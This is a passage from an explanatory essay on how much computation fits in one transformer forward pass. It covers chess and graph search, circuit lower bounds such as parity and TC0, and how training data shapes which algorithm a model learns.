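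To find the best first move, the network must then take the maximum of 30 values at each level of the tree where the player moves, and the minimum where the opponent moves. Comparing values in pairs takes five rounds per level, or 20 for all four levels. At one round per layer, the search needs at least 35 layers, more than the wide model has. The deep model can evaluate the leaves under only one first move at a time, so it needs at least 50 of its 100 layers.

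Counting operations also makes the search look easier than it is in another respect. In the wide model, each feed-forward unit has 16,384 incoming and 16,384 outgoing weights and takes 65,536 operations. So 10^5 operations cover only about one and a half units, which can compute a weighted sum with a threshold but can't judge a chess position carefully. If each leaf needed 100 units, the two million units in all 31 layers would cover about 20,000 leaves, too few even for three moves.

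These figures are for a single token position. A pass over a longer prompt runs the same layers at every position, and the positions after the description of the game can share the work. With 365 such positions, the pass would have enough operations to search six moves ahead, although the network would still have to divide up the tree and combine the results.

A search doesn't have to examine every move, so how far a network can look ahead depends mostly on how well it chooses which moves to consider. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in chess programs, skips moves that can't affect the result. If it always tries the best move first, searching six moves ahead takes only 53,999 leaves instead of 729 million. It uses earlier results to decide what to skip, though, so it needs fewer operations but more dependent steps. A network could instead learn to pick three promising moves in each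 position. Looking ten moves ahead would then produce 59,049 leaves, few enough for one layer of the wide model.

### Simulating a program

Simulating a process step by step mainly uses depth. If a network can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, as in state tracking, the depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In principle, this works for any program, because each step turns the contents of the memory into new contents, and two steps in a row always amount to one larger step. But the description of that larger step can be very long.

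For example, suppose a program repeatedly replaces a number x with 3x + 5. Two steps give 9x + 20, and any number of steps gives a multiple of x plus a constant, so two numbers are enough to record the combined effect. If the program instead replaces x with x² + 1, two steps give x⁴ + 2x² + 2 and three give a polynomial of degree 8. Twenty steps give one of degree 1,048,576, so merging them saves nothing if the network has to write out the polynomial.

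For an arbitrary program, the record has to list the result for every value the memory can hold. Five bits of memory can hold 32 values, slightly more than the 30 states that one feed-forward layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can handle with the simple method for merging records. With 64 bits, the list would have 1.8 × 10^19 entries.

Circuit evaluation is the standard example of a problem without a known shortcut. It is P-complete because any program that runs in polynomial time can be drawn as a circuit in which each group of gates computes the next contents of the memory from the previous ones. A logarithmic-depth method for evaluating circuits would therefore work for all such programs, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

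A deep circuit isn't necessarily hard to evaluate. If each gate in a long chain combines the previous gate's output with one new input bit, the chain has only two states, so its steps can be merged in pairs. The hard circuits carry many bits from level to level and mix them.

When the input describes the circuit, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction takes two layers for each level of gates, so 100 layers can evaluate 50 levels. A network with a fixed circuit built into its weights can evaluate somewhat more levels by using lookup tables. The output of three levels of two-input gates depends on at most eight bits, so a table with 256 rows can replace the three levels. Four levels need up to 65,536 rows for each output bit, which would fill an entire layer of the wide model, and five need up to 4.3 billion.

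A circuit with 1,000 levels and 64 gates per level has 64,000 gates, a negligible share of the 2 × 10^11 operations in one pass, and it passes only 64 bits from each level to the next. But a model that computes three levels per layer would need 334 layers to run it. Some circuits of this size can be computed in fewer levels, and nobody has proved that the others can't. For general programs, the reasonable estimate is still one dependent step per layer, or a few if the steps are very simple.

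### Sikka and Sikka's argument from running time

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base a much broader claim on the number of operations alone. They take a language model to perform about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the width. They argue that the model can't carry out a task in the prompt that takes more operations than that. According to their theorem, a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N. In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, by which programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot.

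The paper also reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt, or about 6.4 billion per token. That is about two operations for each of the model's roughly three billion weights. The formula N²·d, where N is the number of tokens and d is the model's width of 3,072, gives only about 888,000 operations, which is too low by a factor of more than 120,000. The formula includes the comparisons between tokens but leaves out the multiplications by the weights, which make up nearly all the work on short prompts.

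Even by the paper's own formula, the cubic tasks fit within the operation budget at ordinary sizes. If n is smaller than N and N is no larger than d, then n³ is smaller than N²·d. For this Llama model, this holds for every prompt of up to 3,072 tokens. With the measured 6.4 billion operations per token, n³ stays within the budget for prompts of up to about 80,000 tokens.

The paper's examples have further problems:

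- **Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which exceeds n³ for every n. This example doesn't support the theorem at any size.
- **Counting strings.** Listing every string of k tokens takes exponentially many steps. Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to asking how many such strings there are. With n tokens to choose from, the answer is n^k, which takes a few multiplications.
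- **The travelling salesperson.** To verify that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest, they count about 10^17 routes to compare. A well-known exact method instead stores the shortest way to visit each subset of the cities and end at a given city, and it extends these partial routes by one city at a time. It takes on the order of 20² · 2^20 steps, or 4 × 10^8, less than a tenth of what the small Llama model spends on one token.

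The travelling-salesperson method still wouldn't fit easily into one pass, because its widest step has to hold 923,780 partial routes at once. For ten cities, comparing all 181,440 routes takes only about two million additions.

The time hierarchy theorem can't justify these examples, because it proves that some problem needs the additional time without showing that matrix multiplication or route planning does. Like the TC0 bound, it also implies nothing about a particular prompt size.

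Sikka and Sikka also conclude that one model can't reliably verify another's work, because checking a solution would generally take at least as long as finding it. Matrix multiplication is again a counterexample. To check a claimed product C of A and B, one can pick a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. For 100-by-100 matrices, this takes 30,000 multiplications instead of a million. Each test catches a wrong product with probability at least one half, so ten tests miss it less than once in a thousand times.

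The theorem would be hard to refute by experiment, because Sikka and Sikka count even an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination if the task needs more computation than the model can perform. They also expect reasoning models to have the same limits, partly because each step has the same complexity as before. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens performs roughly 10,000 times as many operations as one that writes a single token, so a limit on one pass doesn't apply to the whole response. Their other reason is that reasoning models generate too few tokens for many tasks, but whether that is true depends on the task's size.

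The inference holds when every possible method needs more operations than one pass has. Repeated application of SHA-1 is a plausible case, since nobody knows a shortcut. At about 1,000 operations per application, the budget of 2 × 10^11 rules out chains of more than about 200 million applications. But this budget is the loosest of the three. If each layer computed one of SHA-1's 80 rounds, even the deep model would finish only one application.

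### Playing chess without a search program

Chess shows how much a network can achieve without an exhaustive search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The largest transformer had 270 million weights and 16 layers. It makes one forward pass for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

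In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the Stockfish version that supplied its training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in that data, so the network couldn't have solved most of them from memory. OpenAI's general language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received the game as text, solved 66.5% of the puzzles.

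The researchers also compared models of different depths, each with about nine million weights. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Beyond about eight layers, more depth barely helped at this size. The network predicts the outcome of a search but may not carry one out, so these results don't show how it arrives at its moves.

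### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and chooses a move in one pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

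The researchers first altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered position into its pass on the original. If this made the correct move less likely, the network was using information stored at that square. In the middle layers, the largest effects came from the destination square of the third move in the sequence, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's values in layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The most important unrelated square had a much smaller effect on average.

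One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, the one linking these squares, to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the third move's landing square from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

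These experiments covered only one line of play per position, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked at 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if both lines affect the choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The classifier's accuracy for the seventh move was low but higher than for a random network.

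An exhaustive search of seven moves would have about 2 × 10^10 leaves. Leela's network performs on the order of 10^10 operations per pass, less than one per leaf, so any look-ahead that far has to be highly selective. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by the Leela team, reports a more striking but isolated example, in which its network CF-240M finds a famous long king march from a game by Nigel Short.

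Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a choice of move from the same Leela network after each layer by feeding the intermediate values directly into the output step. The resulting players were rated 993 after the sixth layer, 1,117 after the twelfth and 2,268 after the last. More than half of the total improvement came in the last three layers. Training had prepared only the final layer's values for the output step, so a network with 12 layers would not necessarily play at 1,117.

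In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right first move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and the classifier could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The researchers attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe moves, because 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice. When they shifted the internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648. The same change raised accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the pass was too short to find the right one.

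### Search in graphs

Chess networks can mix lookahead with many rules of thumb, which makes the depth of their search hard to measure. Graph search is easier to control. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a list of one-way links, a start node and a goal, and trained them to output the next node on a path between the two. They measured a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to explore before it can tell the right path from a wrong one.

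Random graphs rarely need more than one or two steps of lookahead, and a model trained on them failed on harder cases. The researchers therefore generated graphs with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, in which simple rules of thumb didn't help. After training on 883 million examples, a six-layer model was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

To find out how the model did this, they changed individual attention weights and traced which ones affected the answer. The results fit an algorithm they call path-merging. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges that set with the one stored at one of its farthest nodes. The reachable distance can double with every layer, as in the path-doubling construction, so six layers could cover up to 64 steps. The trained model didn't always merge the largest sets available, since it had more layers than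 it needed. A model trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models 14 times for each graph size, and the share of runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger models did not do consistently better on graphs of 31 nodes. Models trained instead to predict one step of a written-out search at a time needed only three or four layers, but they still struggled with larger graphs. All of these models were very small, and the researchers allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

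Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs to predict which nodes are connected. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. Their simplified transformer can handle paths of up to 3² = 9 steps with two layers, which is the length of each chain, so depth wasn't the obstacle. By their analysis, training on graphs with longer paths encourages a shortcut, predicting a connection whenever both nodes have many links. When they left those graphs out, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the real algorithm.

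In the simplified transformers, the limit measured after training also matched the theoretical one. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate only for pairs of nodes up to nine steps apart, and three-layer networks only for pairs up to 27 steps apart.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

There is also evidence of planning in a commercial language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced internal computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Anthropic found that after the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", the model was already representing possible rhymes at the line break, and it then wrote the second line to end in "rabbit".

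So the model had selected a word several forward passes before writing it. Making that selection takes little of any computational resource. A network that compared 1,000 possible rhymes would have to hold 1,000 scores at once and would need ten rounds of pairwise comparison to find the best.

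## Testing whether an impossibility result applies at real size

Counting operations, layers and stored values shows what might fit in a forward pass, but only an impossibility result can prove that a computation doesn't fit. Such a result shows that any network smaller than some function of the input length n must fail on some input. To test whether the result limits a particular model, one calculates this bound for the model's input length and checks whether the model's size falls below it.

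Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, explain why the check is necessary. If a bound grows as c^n and c is barely above 1, the bound becomes large only for very long inputs. With c = 1.0001, for example, it is 1.06 at n = 610 and about 10^43 at n = 1,000,000. The input length at which a bound takes effect is often implicit in its proof, but the reader has to calculate it, because the theorem in a paper's introduction usually leaves out the constants.

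### Parity with AND and OR gates

In the 1980s, Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size to compute parity. At depth d, such a circuit for n bits needs at least

2^(c·n^(1/(d−1)))

gates, where c is a positive constant. The next table uses n = 1,000,000 and c = 1.

| Depth d | n^(1/(d−1)) | Minimum number of gates |
|---|---|---|
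| 3 | 1,000 | 10^301 |
| 5 | 31.6 | 3.3 billion |
| 7 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 2.2 |

The bound excludes every circuit anyone could build at depth 3, but only circuits with one or two gates at depth 100. The input would need about 30^99 ≈ 10^146 bits for the bound to require a billion gates at that depth.

Parity of a million bits is easy at depth 100, where the bound becomes negligible. The circuit that combines bits in pairs handles 1,048,576 bits in 20 rounds, with depth 60 and about 5.2 million gates. Since that is about 2^22 gates, the unknown constant c can't be more than about 20 at depth 100.

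This bound is for AC0, so it applies only to transformers with constant precision. The transformers in the TC0 theorems correspond to circuits with threshold gates, for which the known bounds are much weaker.

### Parity with threshold gates

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks (1997), in *Size–Depth Tradeoffs for Threshold Circuits*, proved the first bound for threshold circuits that grows faster than n at every fixed depth. Their gates may give each input any weight. They showed that a circuit of depth d that computes the parity of n bits has at least

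n^(1 + 1/(3^(d−1) − 1)) / (3√2)

wires and at least (n/2)^(1/(2(d−1))) gates. These formulas have no hidden constants, so one can insert n = 1,000,000 directly.

| Depth d | Minimum number of wires | Minimum number of gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 236 million | 708 |
| 3 | 1.33 million | 27 |
| 4 | 401,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 280,000 | 6 |
| 100 | 236,000 | 2 |

Parity depends on every input bit, so any circuit that computes it on a million-bit input needs at least a million wires. At depth 4 and above, the theorem's lower bound is below a million. At depth 4, the bound exceeds one wire per input bit only for inputs of more than 2 × 10^16 bits. At depth 100, the input length would have to be a number with about 10^47 digits.

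The bound weakens so quickly because of how it is proved. Suppose a circuit has n input bits and k wires per input bit. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that one can fix some of the input bits so that every gate on the first level depends on at most one of the bits left free. The first level can then be removed. At least n/(6k²) bits remain free, but the number of wires per free bit can rise from k to 6k³. If repeating this step makes the output constant while some bit is still free, the circuit doesn't compute parity, because flipping that bit should change the output.

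With a million bits and one wire per bit, the first round leaves about 167,000 free bits with 6 wires each. The second leaves 771 free bits with 1,296 wires each, and a third would leave none. The argument therefore rules out a depth-3 circuit with a million wires, but not a depth-4 circuit. Each round roughly cubes the number of wires per bit, so the exponent in the theorem contains 3^(d−1).

A more careful version of the proof replaces the 3 by 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The wire count of known parity circuits follows the same kind of formula with about 1.62, so the bound for parity can't become much stronger. A larger exponent doesn't always give a stronger bound at real sizes. An older bound for depth 3, which assumes weights of moderate size, grows as n^1.2/(log n)^(5/3) instead of n^1.125, but with a hidden constant of 1 it gives only 108,000 wires for a million bits. *Average-Case Lower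 Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* reports that the older bound for depth 2 is about n² wires and that known circuits nearly match it.

### Why stronger threshold bounds are missing

Parity is an easy problem for threshold circuits, but even for harder problems, the best known lower bounds at any depth d have the form n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c greater than 1, according to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024). Simulating a single attention layer takes about n² wires, because every position can interact with every other. Since 1 + c^(−d) is always less than 2, these bounds can't rule out even a transformer with one such layer.

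Chen and colleagues cite Allender and Koucký, and Chen and Tell, for the claim that slightly stronger bounds would have breakthrough consequences. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bound of n^(1 + 1/d) wires at depth d. For a million input bits at depth 100, that is 1.15 million wires, only 15% more than the number of inputs.

*Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) gives a similar example for gates. Finding a function in NC1 that needs more than n^1.1 gates at every constant depth would be enough to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. For a million bits, n^1.1 is about four million.

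The shuffles of five cups show why such a small bound would be enough. Suppose constant-depth circuits with b³ gates could combine any b shuffles into one. To combine n shuffles, one could split them into blocks of b = n^(1/20), combine each block, and repeat this on the results until a single shuffle remained after 20 rounds. The first round has n/b blocks of b³ gates, which is n·b² = n^1.1 gates in total, and later rounds need fewer. The full circuit would therefore have about n^1.1 gates and be 20 times as deep, which is still constant depth. For exponents larger than 3, smaller blocks and more rounds work in the same way. So if constant-depth circuits with n^1.1 gates could never combine n shuffles, constant-depth circuits of any polynomial size couldn't either.

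For a million shuffles, n^(1/20) is 2, and the procedure becomes the familiar method of merging neighbours in pairs.

Much stronger bounds exist for monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates and no negative weights. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) describes functions that a linear-size formula with t alternating levels of AND and OR can compute. A monotone threshold circuit with one level fewer needs exp(n^Ω(1/t)) gates to compute them. This result doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, because they have negative weights. Even if it did, it would exclude little at 100 levels, because exp(n^(1/101)) is only about 3 gates for an input of a million bits.

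### Combining two facts in one attention layer

Some results about transformers are proved without circuits, by counting how much information attention can move. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) study prompts that contain two lists of facts, one giving each person's mother and the other giving each person's profession. To answer a question such as what John's mother does for a living, the model has to compose two functions.

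Let n be the number of entries in each list, H the number of attention heads, d the number of values each head outputs, and p their precision in bits. The theorem states that a single layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n·log₂ n.

The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye knows the list of professions, Grace knows the list of mothers, and Xavier knows the question. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so she has to send enough information for Xavier to look up anyone's profession. There are n^n possible lists of professions, and distinguishing them all takes n·log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier must give a wrong answer for one of them.

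An attention head restricts Faye in the same way. Its output is a weighted average, and the tokens in her list contribute a vector sum of d numbers to the numerator and one number to the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, her tokens contribute H(d + 1)p bits in total. This limit holds even if the feed-forward step can compute any function of these sums, so making that step larger doesn't help.

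With 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16-bit precision, the left side is 32 · 129 · 16 = 66,048 bits. The inequality holds for n of 5,335 or more. At ten tokens per fact, two lists of that length would take roughly 107,000 tokens, which fits in many current context windows, so this bound does exclude something at real size.

In the proof, d is the output size of one head, although the theorem calls it the embedding dimension, which is easy to mistake for the model's width. Using a width of 4,096 instead of the head size of 128 would make the bound appear to start at about 124,000 entries.

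The proof also gives a minimum error rate. If R is the number of missing bits, a layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least R/(3n·log₂ n), averaged over random lists and questions. This minimum is about 17% for 10,000 entries and approaches one third as the lists grow. Just above the threshold of 5,335 entries, it is only about 0.003%, so a layer could still answer most questions correctly.

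The theorem covers only a single layer, which is a serious limitation. With two layers, the position that contains "John" can retrieve "Helen" in the first and use that name to look up her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't hold for multiple layers, but they suspect that deeper models have the same weakness. As support, they cite mistakes that language models make on short lists. Their theorem can't explain those mistakes, because the models have many layers and the lists are far below the threshold.

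The same paper bounds the number of intermediate tokens a one-layer model needs to apply a function repeatedly. In the proof, this number is about √(n/(Hdp))/100. With the same 32 heads, it reaches one only when the function has about 655 million possible inputs.

### Composing functions through many layers

Chen and colleagues extended this approach to several layers and obtained the first limit on multi-layer transformers that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. The model's task is to compose L functions. The prompt lists the functions as tables, with the last one first, and ends with a query. The model has to apply the first function, use the result together with part of the query as input to the second, and so on.

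The order of the tables makes the task hard for models that generate text. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions, so what the model computes in the table for the last function can't depend on which entry the query will need. The proof treats each attention layer as one round of messages between players who each hold one table. It constructs sets of inputs that have different correct answers but that the player with the query still can't tell apart after L rounds.

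According to the theorem, a transformer with L layers can't solve the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Even a very narrow network can solve the problem if it has L + 1 layers. So for a 100-layer model, the theorem is about a chain of 100 functions, and one more layer would make that problem easy.

In the next table, the middle column gives the largest Hdp that the inequality excludes for a million-token prompt. The right column gives the prompt length at which the inequality would exclude a model with 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, for which Hdp = 65,536.

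| Layers L | Largest excluded Hdp at a million tokens | Prompt length needed to exclude Hdp = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 10^77 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 10^1,233 |
| 3 | 1.003 | 10^19,728 |
| 4 | 1.0002 | 10^315,653 |
| 100 | 1 + 5 × 10^(−120) | A number with about 10^121 digits |

A model needs at least one head, one value and one bit, so Hdp is never below 1. For a million tokens, the theorem rules out nothing of practical interest, even at one layer. The specialised one-layer result of Peng and colleagues, by contrast, applies from a few thousand facts. The row for 100 layers is also outside the theorem's range, because the theorem requires L to be at most about log log n, which is 4.3 for a million tokens.

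The exact table sizes in the proof are somewhat less extreme than the simplified inequality suggests. For two layers and Hdp = 65,536, the hard task would need a prompt of about 10^674 tokens. Even with one head, one value and one bit per layer, the two-layer task would need more than 10^134 tokens.

The theorem still matters because it shows that an additional layer can sometimes replace an enormous increase in width. The proof doesn't assume that TC0 differs from any larger class. The theorem also separates models that read only earlier tokens from models that read in both directions, since the latter can compose the L functions in about log L layers. But it is not evidence about a deployed model with 100 layers.

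### Compressed caches

While generating text, a transformer caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With long contexts, the cache takes a lot of memory, so developers use methods that discard part of it. Wang (2026), in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, asks how much of the cache a model must keep to follow a chain of references. Each token names another token, and the model has to find the token reached after k steps.

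Suppose that each layer can attend to only s of the n tokens, and that n is at least 4k. Let m be the number of values per head. Wang proves that the number of layers L must be at least the larger of two quantities:

- k/s, because each layer can bring at most s new tokens within reach of the answer
- log₂ n/(Hmp), because the answer is one of n positions and a layer can deliver only Hmp bits

Both are rounded up. Wang conjectures that one should multiply the two quantities when s is small, but that requires a step nobody has proved.

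With 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, a layer delivers 65,536 bits, while naming one of a million positions takes only 20 bits. The second quantity is therefore 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing. It would exceed 1 only for inputs of more than 2^65,536 tokens, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Even a proof of the conjecture would therefore add nothing for models of ordinary width.

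Wang also proves that a class of arguments has the same problem. These arguments divide the chain into sections, count how many different results the network must distinguish in each, and divide the number of bits this takes by the capacity of a layer. A section ends at one of n positions, so it has at most n possible results. Once a layer can deliver log₂ n bits, the count can't show that a section needs more than one layer, and only the k/s term remains. Wang concedes that this looks almost like a tautology, but it means that stronger bounds will require a different method.

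The k/s term can still rule out some models if the cache is very small. With a million tokens, the longest chain the theorem covers has 250,000 steps. A 100-layer model can't follow it if each layer keeps fewer than about 2,500 tokens, or 0.25% of the input. Wang says that common methods discard 80–90% of the cache. Discarding 90% leaves 100,000 tokens, and the bound then requires only three layers. The bound doesn't apply to methods that merge tokens or store them less precisely, because the theorem assumes that discarded tokens become inaccessible.

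Another of Wang's results gives more informative numbers, but only for an algorithm that follows the chain by repeatedly doubling the distance covered. If the tokens to keep are chosen at random, without regard to the chain, this algorithm has at most a 0.2% chance of success for 1,000 steps, a million tokens and a cache of 100,000. A network might follow the chain in another way, so this doesn't limit the model itself.

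### Logarithmic depth and the two-cycle conjecture

Another kind of bound comes from comparing transformers with networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. Sanford and colleagues, who used this comparison to construct transformers for graph connectivity, also proved that such a network can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers. A problem that needs many rounds on the network therefore also needs many layers in a transformer.

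The hard problem is to distinguish a single ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes. Every node has two links in both cases, so a computer can't distinguish them from a small part of the graph. If each computer doubles the distance it covers along the ring in each round, the problem takes about log N rounds. The two-cycle conjecture is that no method can solve it in substantially fewer rounds if each computer's memory is small compared with the whole graph. Nobody has proved this, but researchers commonly base other results on it. If it is true, transformers whose size grows more slowly than the input need a number of layers proportional to log N to solve the problem.

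A context window of 1,048,576 tokens can hold a ring of 524,288 nodes, with two tokens per link. The base-2 logarithm of the number of nodes is 19, so any model with 100 layers satisfies the bound unless the hidden constant multiplying the logarithm is above five. With a constant of 1, the bound would exceed 100 layers only for graphs of more than 10^30 nodes.

The size condition weakens the result further. The theorem requires the embedding dimension times the number of heads to be at most N^δ, where N is now the number of tokens and δ is below 1. Each computer in the simulation has memory of about N^δ′, with δ′ between δ and 1, and the number of rounds is proportional to L/(δ′ − δ). For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the product is 7,168 · 128 = 917,504, which is N^0.99 for its full window, so δ′ − δ is less than 0.01. If all hidden constants are 1, each layer takes more than 100 rounds, and the conjecture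 implies that the model needs at least a fifth of a layer.

Perhaps a more careful simulation could count only the values each head carries. With 128 heads carrying 128 values each, the product would be 16,384, or N^0.7, and the bound would rise to about six layers, compared with the 61 in V4-Pro.

Sanford and colleagues obtain the same kind of result for a task in which the model repeatedly looks up an earlier occurrence of a token and reads what followed it. For k lookups, the required depth is proportional to log k. The result is useful for comparing transformers with architectures that read one token at a time, but even for a million lookups, log₂ k is only about 20.

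### A bound that applies to formulas of 610 symbols

Some impossibility results apply at small sizes. In the early 1970s, Stockmeyer and Meyer set out to prove that it is infeasible to decide whether short statements in a certain logical language are true. The language has variables for whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, the usual logical connectives, and phrases such as "for every" and "there exists".

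Stockmeyer and Meyer's "Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic" proves that any circuit that correctly decides whether each statement of up to 610 symbols in a particular logical language is true has more than 10^125 gates. The language has 63 symbols, which take six bits each, so the circuit's input has only 3,660 bits. Each gate may compute any function of two bits, and the circuit may have any depth. By their estimate, the known universe has room for at most 10^125 tightly packed protons.

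This result applies to language models without any assumption about TC0. Current models fit well within Sheffield and colleagues' cap of 10^26 gates. Replacing each of these 32-bit gates with a table of roughly 10^21 two-input gates would bring the total to only about 10^47. No model within the cap can therefore decide all statements of up to 610 symbols in one pass. Even a trillion passes wouldn't be enough, so a model can't overcome this limit by writing out its reasoning.

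Random guessing doesn't help much. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit using random bits still needs 10^125 gates to be right with probability at least two thirds on each statement of 614 symbols. However, the theorem doesn't show how common the hard statements are, so a model may answer most statements correctly and fail on only a few. The theorem also applies equally to people and to every other computer.

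The proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that no short phrase can describe", a short phrase that seems to describe that very number. A short formula in the logical language can describe a function that no circuit below a certain size can compute. A small circuit that decided all short formulas could then compute that function, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on the circuit's internal structure, so depth doesn't weaken it.

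But the method works only for problems that can encode extremely long computations. Stockmeyer and Meyer note that problems in NP don't seem able to do this, and most tasks that people give to language models are much simpler still. For problems in NP, the best lower bounds they list for unrestricted circuits with any type of two-input gate are at most 3n gates, or three million gates for a million-bit input.

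### What remains when a bound vanishes

A bound can also be exact and still exclude nothing. Impagliazzo and colleagues cite a proof that computing the parity of n bits takes at least 4n − 4 gates if the circuit may use only AND, OR and NOT. The parity of two bits is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which takes four gates, and combining n bits takes n − 1 such steps, so 4n − 4 gates are always enough. For a million bits this is about four million gates, compared with roughly 10^11 operations per token in V4-Pro. Here the comparison is good evidence that size isn't the obstacle, because a circuit that meets the bound exists.

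For most problems, no such circuit is known, and a weak lower bound mainly reflects how little anyone can prove. The same kind of counting argument that shows V4-Pro cannot compute most functions of three tokens also shows that almost all yes-or-no functions of 100 bits need more than 10^25 gates. Yet for problems in NP, the known lower bounds at 100 bits are only a few hundred gates.

The lack of a theorem forbidding a task therefore doesn't show that a model can do it. To show that a network of its size could, someone has to give weights that work, as Merrill and Sabharwal did for state tracking. No one has constructed a network that computes 500 successive applications of SHA-1 in 61 layers, or proved that none exists.

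## Comparing what a network could compute with what trained models do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them by adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. A rule of thumb that works on most examples can reduce those errors almost as well as a correct algorithm. A trained model may therefore do much less in one forward pass than its depth and width allow.

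### How training data selects an algorithm

Two layers are enough for a transformer to determine graph connectivity over paths of nine steps, yet the two-layer transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on random graphs failed on pairs of ten-node chains. They tried many training settings and added layers, but none of the models generalised. The models also failed on graphs made of two separate groups, with every node linked to all the others in its group.

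To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed their simplified transformer. If its weights treat all nodes alike, the weights of each layer split into two parts:

W = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J

Here I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and A and B are small matrices of learned numbers. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. The part with I combines information only between nodes that share neighbours, and over several layers it computes powers of the link table, which is the correct algorithm. The part with J adds up information from all nodes regardless of the links, which is the shortcut based on how many links the two nodes have.

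Training on disconnected graphs shrinks the J part, because it wrongly predicts connections between their separate pieces. Training on connected graphs with paths longer than 3^L steps strengthens it, because the correct algorithm can't handle paths that long in L layers, while the J part's rule of thumb gives the right answer. In one run of 10,000 training steps, both parts grew for roughly the first 200, and after that the data determined which part dominated.

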